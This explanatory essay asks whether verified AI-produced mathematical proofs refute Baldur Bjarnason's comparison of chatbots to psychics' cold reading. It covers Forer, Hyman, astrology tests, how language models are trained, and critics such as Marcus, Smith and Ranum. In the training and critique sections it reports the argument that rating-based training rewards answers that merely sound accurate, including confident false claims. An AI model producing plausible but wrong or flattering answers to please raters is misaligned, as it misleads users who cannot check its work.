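# Language models, cold reading and hard mathematics: whether verified solutions defeat the comparison with psychic fraud

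## What cold reading is and how language models are trained

Cold reading is a set of techniques for making a stranger believe that the reader knows things about them. The reader makes likely guesses, watches the stranger's reactions, and relies on the stranger to interpret what they hear. Fortune-tellers, mediums and stage magicians all use it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer requests. Since 2023 some critics, including the web developer Baldur Bjarnason in an essay that year, have argued that chatbots seem intelligent for the same reason psychics seem to read minds. Language models have meanwhile solved famous open problems in mathematics with proofs that computers have checked, and these proofs are the obvious reply to the critics.

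### A reading, move by move

In an invented example, Joan, who is in her fifties, visits a tarot reader she has never met. The reader turns over a card and says, "You're harder on yourself than people realise, and you have abilities you've never properly used." Joan nods. She has accepted a Forer statement, also called a Barnum statement, which is true of almost everyone but which the listener takes as a specific description of themselves. The reader risks almost nothing by saying it, and it persuades Joan early on that the cards work.

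"You're quiet, on the whole," the reader goes on, "but with the right people you can be the loudest one at the table." Magicians call this a rainbow ruse. The magician Ian Rowland explains in *Cold Reading Techniques* that the statement mentions both a common trait and its absence, so most people find something in it to relate to. The sentence would be true of Joan almost whatever she was like.

To get a fact from Joan, the reader next uses the vanishing negative, a question worded so that the reader can claim to have already known either answer. The reader asks, "You haven't moved house lately, have you?" Joan says that she has, in March, and the reader replies, "Yes, I thought so. I keep seeing boxes." If she had said no, the reader would have answered, "No, I thought not, you're settled where you are." *Cold Reading*, a physics course page at Southern Methodist University, lists the same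 trick as "Yes/No".

The reader then makes a burst of guesses. "I'm getting a J. John, or Jean, maybe James. Somebody with trouble in the chest. There's a ring, or it could be a watch. And who's the dog?" Joan says that her uncle Jim died of a heart attack. "Jim, yes. He wants you to know he's all right." This technique, called shotgunning, means making many guesses so that the listener remembers the few that are right. None of these guesses was very unlikely. J is among the most common first initials in the United States, as SMU points out, and "chest" covers every disease of the heart and lungs. Some performers make far more guesses than Joan's reader did. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, an entry in a reference work on psychical research, cites a count of 72 different first names that one medium offered in a single show.

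Joan supplied the uncle, his name, his illness and the house move. She may well go home and tell her family that the reader knew about Jim's heart. In *Cold Reading*, the psychologist Ray Hyman (1977) describes watching a tea-leaf reader whose client did three quarters of the talking and afterwards insisted that she had not spoken a word. Even a clearly wrong statement does little damage. If Joan rejects a statement about a new financial opportunity, the reader can tell her to look out for one in the coming months. Rowland calls this a time revision.

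According to the Psi Encyclopedia, there is little experimental evidence that clients recall the statements they rated accurate any better than the rest, although writers on cold reading often assume that clients remember the hits and forget the misses. There is much stronger evidence that clients readily accept generic statements.

In hot reading, the reader pretends to divine facts that were gathered beforehand. An assistant might search the coat that Joan left in the hall, or the reader might look her up on social media the night before. Readers often combine hot and cold reading, and even Hyman counts some advance research as part of the cold reader's craft. The distinction still matters because the two methods fail in different ways. A cold reader has no specific knowledge and depends on the client to provide it, while a hot reader has that knowledge and deceives the client only about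 where it came from.

### Why generic descriptions persuade

The classic demonstration is in psychologist Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave the 39 students in an introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their hobbies, hopes and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Before learning that the sketches were identical, the students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic personality characteristics, from zero (poor) to five (perfect). The mean rating was 4.26. Sixteen students gave it a five, and only five students rated it below four.

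The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average. Thirty-eight of the 39 students agreed that they were self-critical, while only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Forer was more troubled by the conclusions students drew about the questionnaire from the sketch. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a two, yet rated the questionnaire four out of five as a way of revealing personality.

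Most of these statements were true, or at least the students sincerely thought so. But Forer pointed out that a statement that fits everybody cannot distinguish one person from another, so a client's agreement is no evidence that the test, or the person giving it, has revealed anything about the client. He called the practice of checking a description by asking its subject "personal validation". Later writers use the term "subjective validation" for judging a statement accurate because one can relate it to oneself.

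A single class, taught by the experimenter and with no comparison group, is weak evidence for a general law. Hyman summarises later experiments that provide some further evidence. C. R. Snyder's group at the University of Kansas gave people a stock sketch and told some of them that it was true of people in general. They typically rated its fit between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. Others, who believed the same sketch had been written for them personally, rated it around 4.5. In another experiment, Norman Sundberg gave 44 students two sketches each, one fake and the other written by experienced psychologists from the student's own results on a standard personality test. Twenty-six students picked the fake as the better description. Guessing would give 22, so the result suggests that the students could not tell which sketch was about them, though it hardly proves that people prefer the fake.

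Hyman argues that a reading works because it draws on the ordinary process by which people understand what they are told, not because clients are stupid. Words seldom carry enough information on their own, so the listener fills in the rest from context and memory. A client given vague and partly contradictory statements treats them as a problem to solve, searching their own life for whatever would make them fit. Hyman even suggests that the client needs some intelligence for a reading to work. In an extreme case, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had subjects ask a "counsellor" in the next room yes-or-no questions about a personal problem. The counsellor replied from a list of random yeses and noes, but the typical subject came away sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and given sound advice.

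The same process can deceive the person giving the reading. Hyman began reading palms as a teenager to earn money. He did not believe in palmistry but pretended to, because confidence sells. Satisfied clients kept telling him that he was right, and after a few years he was a firm believer. Then Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist whom he respected, suggested that he try telling clients the opposite of what the lines on their hands indicated. Clients were just as satisfied. Hyman concluded that a reader may deceive consciously but is often "a victim of personal validation" too.

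### Testing a psychic

A client's satisfaction proves little, so a fair test has to measure something else. Usually, the client is asked to pick out their own reading. Joan would receive her reading and two meant for other people, all without names, and choose the one that fits her best. She would have a one in three chance of guessing correctly, so the experimenter repeats the test with many clients and checks whether they choose correctly more than a third of the time. The client must not know which reading is theirs, and in a double-blind test the people running the session don't know either, so they can't give it away with a glance or a hint.

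The physicist Shawn Carlson ran a test of this kind on astrologers. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), a preprint of the paper that *Nature* published in December 1985, describes the design. Carlson sent out more than 220 birth charts, each with three profiles from a standard personality questionnaire. One profile belonged to the person born under that chart, and the other two belonged to other participants. The astrologers returned answers for 116 charts. Those who advised on the design had predicted that their colleagues would pick the right profile at least half the time, which would mean at least 58 correct answers. Guessing would give about 39, usually within five or so either way. The astrologers got 40 right, or 34 per cent.

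In another part of the experiment, participants tried to pick out an astrologer's description of them from a set of three, and did no better than chance. Carlson did not count this against astrology, because the participants had also failed to recognise their own questionnaire profiles and so were poor judges of whether any reading described them accurately.

Ertel (2009) disputes the analysis in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, objecting that the sample was small and that randomly chosen profiles were sometimes too alike to tell apart. Ertel also pooled the astrologers' first and second choices and found 86 hits, where chance predicts about 77. Guessing would do at least this well about 5 per cent of the time (p = .054). The astrologers' ten-point ratings gave p = .037. Ertel concludes that these results make Carlson's verdict against astrology untenable, though they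 do not verify astrology. Ertel is right that a small test can miss a small effect, but this conclusion seems too generous to the astrologers. The two results are not independent, because they come from the same people judging the same charts, and the pooled result falls well short of the threshold that Carlson had fixed in advance.

A larger test produced a similar result to Carlson's. Greenberg and Ferretti (2024), in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, asked 152 astrologers to match 12 people to their birth charts, choosing from five charts each time. They averaged 2.49 correct matches, compared with 2.4 expected from guessing, and nobody got more than five. The five participants who called themselves world-class experts averaged 2.2, but believed afterwards that they had averaged about ten. There is no reason to doubt that their confidence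 was sincere.

### How a language model is trained

Hyman's article, written 45 years before ChatGPT, calls an early chatbot "a primitive cold reader". The program, Doctor, was written by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT and imitated a psychotherapist by turning the patient's typed sentences into questions. When it could not match a sentence to one of its patterns, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum wrote Doctor's rules by hand, whereas a modern language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that are set by training.

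Training begins with next-word prediction. Developers collect web pages, books, computer code and other text, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

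This stage rewards agreement with what people actually wrote, so the answer most writers give scores well whether it is a fact or a myth. Some text is hard to predict without working something out. After "47 × 38 =", the next text is nearly always 1,786, and a model that can multiply will get a smaller penalty than one that guesses any plausible four-digit number. The penalty depends only on the prediction, not on how the model arrived at it.

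A model at this stage continues text, so it may follow a question with five more, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Developers therefore add training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher.

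Here the model is rewarded for producing answers that raters prefer. Raters who know the subject or look things up tend to prefer correct answers, so the training then also favours correctness. A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how it reads, so a wrong answer that looks as good to that rater as a right one gets the same reward.

Training on checkable answers replaces the rater with a program. This method became central from 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The developers start with tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with a known numerical answer or coding tasks with a set of tests. The model attempts each task many times, each time writing a chain of thought, the text that comes before its final answer, and the program checks the result. If three of sixteen attempts reach the right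 number, the training software adjusts the parameters so that text like those three becomes more probable and text like the other thirteen less so. For proofs, the marker can be a proof assistant, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules.

This scheme rewards only correct answers, regardless of how well they are written. If the program checks only the final number, a correct one gets full marks even when the argument for it is bad. No program can reliably score a letter of condolence or advice about whether to leave a job, so for requests like these developers still rely heavily on ratings from people or from models used in their place. A current chatbot has usually been through all of this training, and the same parameters produce its proofs and its advice.

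## The comparison with psychics and the reply from mathematics

Bjarnason's essay *The LLMentalist Effect*, published on 4 July 2023, sets out the comparison between chatbots and psychics in full. He described the essay as a theory of "the statistical illusion that makes LLMs [large language models] feel intelligent to some". He had spent about a year researching how software businesses use these models, and it puzzled him that so many people thought chatbots were intelligent. He could see only two explanations. Either the industry had accidentally invented "a completely new kind of mind" that worked on unknown principles or, as he concluded, the intelligence was an illusion in the user's mind.

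He got the idea from the way believers talked. They sounded awed and a little frightened and urged doubters to keep an open mind, much as people do after an impressive session with a medium. He took a possible mechanism from another blogger, Terence Eden, who had written about how often chatbot replies contain Forer statements.

### Six stages

Bjarnason divides a psychic's performance into six stages and finds a counterpart for each in a conversation with a chatbot. The person the psychic fools is called the "mark".

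| Stage | With a psychic | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The audience selects itself | Sceptics mostly stay at home | Sceptics seldom use chatbots, and enthusiasts use them a lot |
| 2. Setting the scene | Dim lights, publicity, and a warning that spirits can be hard to hear | Hype, a chat window, and a warning that it is early days |
| 3. Narrowing down | The psychic makes a likely guess in the direction of one row, and somebody reacts | The user types a request, and some users stay to talk |
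| 4. Testing the mark | A burst of likely guesses shows whether the mark believes | Users test themselves, and those who find the replies convincing carry on |
| 5. The validation loop | The mark relates each statement to their own life | The user takes each reply as a reasoned answer to their own case |
| 6. Belief | "That psychic is the real thing" | "This chatbot thinks" |

The first two stages would fit almost any exciting new product, so the comparison depends mainly on the fourth and fifth. Bjarnason explains these by saying that a model returns the kind of reply that texts like the user's usually get in its training data. The data are so vast that they contain something plausible for nearly every request, and the user supplies the impression that the reply is specific and intelligent.

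He says most people don't fall for this because they treat the chatbot as a tool, taking the first answer or rewording the request until they get what they want. In his view, long conversations draw people in, and intelligence is no protection because clever people use their cleverness to find reasons for what they already want to believe. He concludes that users' reports can't settle whether a chatbot is intelligent, any more than happy clients can prove that a psychic has a gift.

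Bjarnason also argues that training on human ratings might make a program behave like a cold reader without anybody planning it. Raters rank whole answers, so they can't mark a particular mistake. He supposes that most of them are badly paid, know little about the subject and have no time to check facts, so they judge by tone and sentence structure. The model trained on their choices then rewards answers that sound accurate. Bjarnason concludes that this training optimises chatbots for Forer statements, vanishing negatives, shotgunning and the cold reader's other techniques.

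The first half of this is plausible, but the second half doesn't follow. An invented date or book title isn't a Forer statement, yet it can sound as accurate as a real one. If raters reward whatever sounds right, we should expect confident, specific errors at least as much as vague flattery. Bjarnason doesn't count how often chatbots produce either, and he wrote before training on checkable answers became central.

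### Three claims that need separate evidence

Bjarnason runs together three claims:

- **(a)** A chatbot's output is statistically generic, and only seems specific.
- **(b)** Users' impressions are no evidence that a chatbot has any ability.
- **(c)** Consulting a chatbot amounts to phoning a psychic.

Bjarnason's claim about users' impressions has the best support, from Forer's class and from the astrologers who were confident in their matches. That makes impressions poor evidence of an ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing. A good doctor and a charming quack may both have delighted patients, so we can't distinguish them by their patients' delight. Even if Bjarnason is entirely right about impressions, he still needs other evidence that the output is generic.

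Bjarnason's argument that a language model's replies are generic because they are "statistically likely" confuses two senses of that phrase. A Forer statement is generic because it is true of almost everyone. A model's reply is likely given the particular text that came before it, so it can be the most probable reply and still fit only one request. For example, the most likely continuation of "47 × 38 =" is the wrong answer to nearly every other multiplication. Bjarnason is right that models produce probable text, but it doesn't follow that the text is generic.

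The tests of astrologers suggest a way to check whether a chatbot's replies are generic. A judge would receive ten people's requests and the chatbot's replies in shuffled order, then try to match them. Instructions for cutting a digital model into three pieces would be easy to match. Replies to ten people who wondered whether to leave their jobs might be much harder. The answer probably depends on the kind of request, so a blanket claim that all output is generic would be too broad.

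The comparison with phoning a psychic is the broadest of the three. Bjarnason applies it to decisions, rankings, assessments, strategy, analysis and "any other form of reasoning". He supports it partly with a list of uses that companies had proposed for AI, such as reading minds from brain scans, spotting criminals by their faces and vetting job applicants for honesty, all of which psychics have offered too. The overlap is uncomfortable for the industry, but it shows only that AI companies and psychics sometimes sell the same service, not that their products work the same way. He also points to invented facts and bad summaries. These are good reasons to distrust a chatbot, but an unreliable adviser still differs from a psychic. Joan's tarot reader had no information about her, whereas an encyclopaedia with a mistake on every tenth page still contains a great deal of information that a reader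 who checks it can use.

### Marcus, Smith and Ranum

In 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, discussed Bjarnason's essay in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* He called it "Both damning and correct" and added that people who believe in these models "have played themselves". Marcus already thought the models' blunders made their limits obvious, but he could not understand why so many people took the models seriously. Bjarnason's essay explained to him why people overlooked the blunders. Marcus offered no new evidence that the output was generic.

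His own earlier evidence was better because it did not depend on anyone's impressions. Marcus (2023), in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, discussed MathGLM, a model that often got long multiplications wrong even though it had been trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. He pointed out that 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029, with "no partial credit for coming close", and concluded that no amount of data would make such models truly understand multiplication. If wrong products are evidence that a model lacks a mathematical ability, correct proofs ought to be evidence that a model has one.

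Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, preferred a comparison with stage magic. In a February 2025 Mind Matters article, *The Large Language Model (LLM) “Superpower” Illusion Dies Hard*, he writes that chatbots are "very much like a magic act" because their confident answers hide a lack of intelligence. His main example is J. B. Rhine, who ran millions of tests of extrasensory perception from the 1930s onwards. Rhine's subjects guessed the order of 25 cards, five each of five symbols, so guessing alone should give about five hits. When a subject scored unusually badly, Rhine took it as a sign that the subject was using psychic power to embarrass him. When the guesses didn't match the cards, he checked whether they matched the next card, or the one after that. Yet Rhine was a sharp observer of claims he didn't want to believe. At a celebrated medium's séance in 1926,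 he saw that she was only loosely tied to her chair, and he exposed her.

Smith objects that a model doesn't know how its text relates to the world and cannot judge uncertainty. He does not say that chatbots speak in Forer statements, and his comparison doesn't need them to, since a conjuror can produce a very specific card. To illustrate his objection, he imagines a murder trial in which the prosecutor offers a last-minute deal. An experienced lawyer weighs the evidence, the jury and how the client might come across as a witness, and Smith sees no way for a chatbot to do this well. He calls ChatGPT "astonishing" but would never let it make an important decision for him. His objection is a narrower and more defensible version of the comparison with phoning a psychic, because it concerns decisions that nobody can check in advance.

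The most detailed reply to Bjarnason came in December 2025 from the blogger Marcus Ranum, who had written his own version of Weizenbaum's chatbot in 1983. In *A psychic’s con*, Ranum (2025) first rejects the choice between an accidental new mind and an illusion. He proposes a third possibility, that engineers deliberately imitated parts of how human minds seem to work, well enough that some of the results look lifelike. He compares this to a phone app that simulates two dice. If the app works properly, the players can get on with their game, and nobody calls the number on the screen an illusion.

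Ranum next objects that Bjarnason mistakes a component for the whole system. He thinks that judging a chatbot only on its production of plausible text, which is one of the things it does, is like judging a person by the brain region that handles speech. The warning is fair, because knowing how a part works doesn't reveal what the whole can do, but Ranum is rather vague about what the other components are. He also insists that nobody has ever said there is intelligence in a language model. One of his own readers replied that this was "flat out wrong", since plenty of promoters had.

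Ranum's best argument comes from his workshop. He was polishing a short Japanese blade of tamahagane, a traditional steel, and the surface kept turning brown and muddy. ChatGPT told him that this steel needs very different stones from the modern alloy he had learned on, and listed suitable ones, from a natural stone costing $3,000 to cheap synthetics. A human teacher confirmed the point about the steel the next day. Later, the pattern along the edge of the blade came up brightly, and the chatbot told him that it was supposed to appear at about that stage. On another occasion, he needed to divide an object into three in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and got exactly the right commands. These answers are too specific to be mistaken for a cold reader's "you tend to be hard on yourself". The Blender commands are the clearer case because it is easy to check whether they divided the object into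 three, while there is only Ranum's word for how much the advice helped with the blade.

Ranum weakens his case by including a personality reading. He had the chatbot describe him and called the result "brutal. And true," much as Forer's students judged their own readings accurate. He even expected the chatbot to bring up an embarrassing incident from a few days earlier, which would count as hot reading if a psychic did it.

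A reader in the comments, sonofrojblake, who had used Rowland's cold-reading techniques on people himself, came to the opposite conclusion. He had asked a chatbot for a picture of a dragon flying to the right, and the dragon kept coming out facing left. When he asked whether the dragon in the picture faced right, the chatbot answered yes, in bold type. It gave the correct side only after he told it to imagine a line from the dragon's eye through its snout. He decided that he was dealing with "a more complicated Eliza". But "the dragon is facing to the right" is a specific statement that turned out to be false, and a cold reader avoids saying anything that a client can refute so easily. Errors like this one are evidence that chatbots are unreliable and that they don't speak only in generalities.

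### What the critics have said since the mathematical results

In *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, Bjarnason (2026) tells a reader that his views on the models are roughly what they were when he wrote his book. He considers them useful for a very narrow set of purposes, and even then only with care. But his opinion of the software industry has hardened, and he accuses it of reading his lists of harms and asking only about the productivity gains. In *The two worlds of programming*, Bjarnason (2026) returns to credulity, writing that faith healers and homeopaths prosper because people want to believe in magic. But he attributes the quarrel over AI coding tools to developers' differing views of their industry. Those who thought it was healthy welcome a tool that speeds it up, while those who thought it was already in crisis expect the tool to make things worse. Neither essay discusses mathematics,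 so his answer to the proofs of 2026 is unknown.

Marcus has written repeatedly about such mathematical results, and his position has moved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed eighty years earlier. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus called this "Clearly impressive" but complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many attempts had failed: "we have a numerator but not a denominator". In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) allowed that they might be a real step towards general intelligence, but said they might also be merely a clever use of Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for anyone to tell.

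On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing". His reservations were that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. The news reminded him of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and, he says, led to little outside chess.

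None of these three posts suggests that mathematicians only imagine that the proofs are good. In 2024 Marcus agreed that believers were fooling themselves. He now asks how much the humans contributed, how many attempts failed and whether the success will carry over to other work. These are better questions, but in asking them he assumes that there is a success to explain.

### The argument, premise by premise

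The reply from mathematics is the argument that verified solutions to hard problems refute the psychic comparison. A verified result is one whose correctness somebody has established by a check that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Cold reading works only through the listener's interpretation.
2. A proof is right or wrong whatever its reader wishes.
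3. Language models have produced correct proofs for problems that nobody had solved.
4. So their output is not all generic text that users validate for themselves.

The word "only" makes Premise 1 too strong. Joan's reader guessed a J, and Joan had an uncle Jim. Someone who makes enough guesses will sometimes be right without any help from the listener. A critic could say that a model making thousands of attempts is also shotgunning, but shotgunning succeeds because each guess is easy and the listener is a lenient judge. A proof with a thousand steps fails if one of them is wrong, and no checker will excuse the error. The premise still works if it allows for luck with easy guesses as well as interpretation, since neither would produce a long proof.

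**Premise 2.** Mathematicians have had an exact definition of proof for about a century. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) quotes a version he credits to David Hilbert, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a single rule. The rule is that if the sequence already contains A and "A implies B", then B may come next. For example, if it contains "12 is divisible by 4" and "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even", the next line may be "12 is even". The rule does not allow a reader's wishes to justify adding "12 is a lucky number".

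Mathematicians rarely write proofs in a form that software can check. They write prose, leave out steps they consider routine, and rely on colleagues to fill the gaps. Hyman's clients also filled gaps. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* warns that a model's step-by-step explanation can easily be an argument that only sounds logical, which a proof assistant would reject. Different readers might therefore reach different verdicts on a prose proof, even though its correctness doesn't depend on them. The premise is safest for proofs that software has checked.

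According to Marcus, the Riemann proof runs to 250,000 pages, which nobody could have read in the two days between the announcement and his post. One of his readers asked whether a proof that no one can understand is really a solution. That is a reasonable worry about the proof's value to mathematicians, but it would be a very odd defence of the comparison with psychics, because a psychic's statements get all their meaning from the client, while this proof was correct before anybody had understood it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) similarly has no doubt that people will find uses for the ideas in the 372 papers of OpenAI's October release "if and when" the relevant mathematicians understand them.

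**Premise 3.** The existence of the proofs is beyond dispute, so the serious objection is about who produced them. Alpöge steered Claude for months. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then alleged that he and Alpöge had already made significant progress, and that OpenAI's researchers had heard about their method before they gave the problem to OpenAI's model. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI owes him credit and the model had a valuable hint. But even on his account, the model finished the proof from a single prompt. Turning a rumour about a method into a complete proof takes much more than repeating what one has heard, as a psychic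 can do after hearing that a client's uncle has died.

Marcus's missing denominator is also a problem for this premise, because a few reported successes could conceal any number of failures. The second round of First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, does supply a denominator. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that several models attempted the set in 2026 and the best of them got six or seven problems right. This result counts heavily against the psychic comparison, because generic text would solve none of them.

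Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, points out that models find proofs of difficult statements as well as counterexamples. This is a reply to critics who might put the successes down to a knack for counterexamples, where a patient search for one odd object can be enough. Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the Erdős result, did think that persistence on a path most people had dismissed played a large part in it. Gowers, a leading mathematician, was writing in August, just after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was a question about how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow, which he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. He adds that models can't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results.

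The strongest objection to the conclusion that not all of the models' output is generic is that it establishes so little. It is compatible with nearly everything else the critics believe. It doesn't show that a model reasons, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as far from settled, or that a chatbot gives good advice about a marriage. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in an email that Marcus published in May, warned against "ambitious generalizations from fields like math and coding". He compared the models to design software, which let architects attempt more daring buildings but wasn't a better architect itself. These points are correct, and they are a fair warning to people who cite the proofs as evidence of general wisdom. But the argument was only meant to show that some of the output isn't generic, which Bjarnason's essay denies.

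The reply therefore refutes claim (a), that the output is statistically generic, at least as a claim about everything language models write. It doesn't affect claim (b), that users' impressions are no evidence. Mathematicians who insist on a proof assistant seem to agree with Bjarnason about that, since they won't accept a proof just because it reads well. Claim (c), that consulting a chatbot is like phoning a psychic, fails in its original form, because Bjarnason applied it to every kind of reasoning and chatbots, unlike psychics, have supplied new theorems. It could still be true of questions where nobody checks the answer.

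The proofs also undermine his opening choice between an illusion in the user's mind and a mysterious new mind. An illusion can't account for them, but they don't require a new mind either. Developers can train a real ability into a program by a known procedure, whether or not the program has anything worth calling a mind.

### What a satisfied client is worth as evidence

Probability theory lets us compare a happy client with a checked proof as evidence of a real ability. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the ability is real, divided by its probability if the ability is not real. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the ability is real after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

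The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Joan's sister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the tarot reader has a gift, which is odds of 1 to 9. Joan comes home satisfied. The chance of that would be 0.90 if the reader had a gift and 0.85 if not, since cold reading would still satisfy most people. Now suppose the sister also starts at 10 per cent on whether a certain language model can find new mathematics, and the model then produces a checked proof of a famous open problem. A model with the ability might do this in a given year with a probability of 0.30, since the problems are hard. A model without it would appear to do so with a probability of only 0.001, which allows for a faulty check or a proof that somebody had secretly supplied.

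| Evidence | Probability if the ability is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the ability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A satisfied client | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| A checked proof of an open problem | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 | 97% |

Joan's satisfaction multiplies the odds by 1.06 and raises her sister's estimate by half a percentage point. The proof multiplies the odds by 300, which turns 1 to 9 into about 33 to 1. Joan's satisfaction was more probable than the proof, at 0.90 against 0.30, but it is weak evidence because it would probably have happened anyway.

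Chatbots have a great many satisfied users, but Bjarnason's point about testimonials holds however many there are. On the invented figures, a hundred clients who all went home happy would multiply the odds by about 300, as much as the proof. That calculation assumes that the clients are independent of one another and that the success rate of cold reading is exactly 0.85, and nobody knows that rate so precisely. If it is really 0.90, the ratio is 1, and no number of happy clients would change the odds.

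The figure of 0.001 is just as much a guess. Someone who suspects that companies often feed models the key idea, or that human experts do most of the work, might put the chance of such a proof without the ability at 0.05. The ratio then falls from 300 to 6, which leaves the sister 40 per cent confident instead of 97. Most of the sensible disagreement about the mathematical results is about this number, and settling it requires evidence about how each proof was produced.

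The ratio also depends on which ability is in question. In Smith's murder trial, suppose the sister gives a 10 per cent chance that the same model would advise the defendant well. A model that gives good legal advice might prove the theorem with probability 0.30, and one that gives bad legal advice with probability 0.25. The ratio is then 1.2, and the proof raises her confidence in the model's legal advice from 10 per cent to just under 12.

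## How a claimed proof is checked, and what has passed

Joan's sister put the chance of a false alarm at 0.001, partly to allow for a faulty check. Whether that figure is reasonable depends on how people check claimed solutions. Their great advantage is that a solution can be very hard to find but easy to check.

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. Any calculator that shows eleven digits is enough to refute him:

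27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The four terms on the left are 14,348,907; 4,182,119,424; 16,105,100,000; and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is also the value of the right side. Checking this takes a minute and no knowledge of number theory. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found the equation by computer search in 1966, about two centuries after Euler. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers below 144, and they could not know in advance that the search would end there, or end at all.

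One counterexample was enough because Euler had made a claim about all positive whole numbers. Nobody can establish such a claim by trying cases, because there are infinitely many, so it needs a proof. Proofs are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and the writer could choose between ten plausible moves at each one. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves, far more than any computer could try, but somebody who already has the right sequence needs to check only 100 small steps.

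The person checking doesn't have to trust whoever found the proof, either. According to lecture notes from MIT, a language model's search for a proof can be as complex and unreliable as you like, as long as a small, independent program checks the result. Joan, by contrast, was the only judge of whether the reading fitted her, and the tarot reader had spent an hour trying to sway her judgement.

### Calculation, expert reading and software

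The quickest check is direct calculation, which was enough to confirm that the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is false. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Near any input, such a map stretches or squeezes space by a factor called the Jacobian determinant. Where that factor isn't zero, different nearby inputs always give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always recover the input from the output.

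On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a map that refutes this in three dimensions, and he credited its construction to Anthropic's model Fable. Meng and Yang (2026), in *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture*, write the map out in full. With inputs x, y and z, and with u standing for 1 + xy, its three outputs are:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the condition. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output alone doesn't reveal which input produced it. The bottom formula is the easiest to check. For (1, −3/2, 13/2) it gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the other outputs takes only arithmetic with fractions, and checking the determinant takes a little calculus.

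The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force. For the determinant to be constant, as many as 1,329 coefficients have to cancel, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

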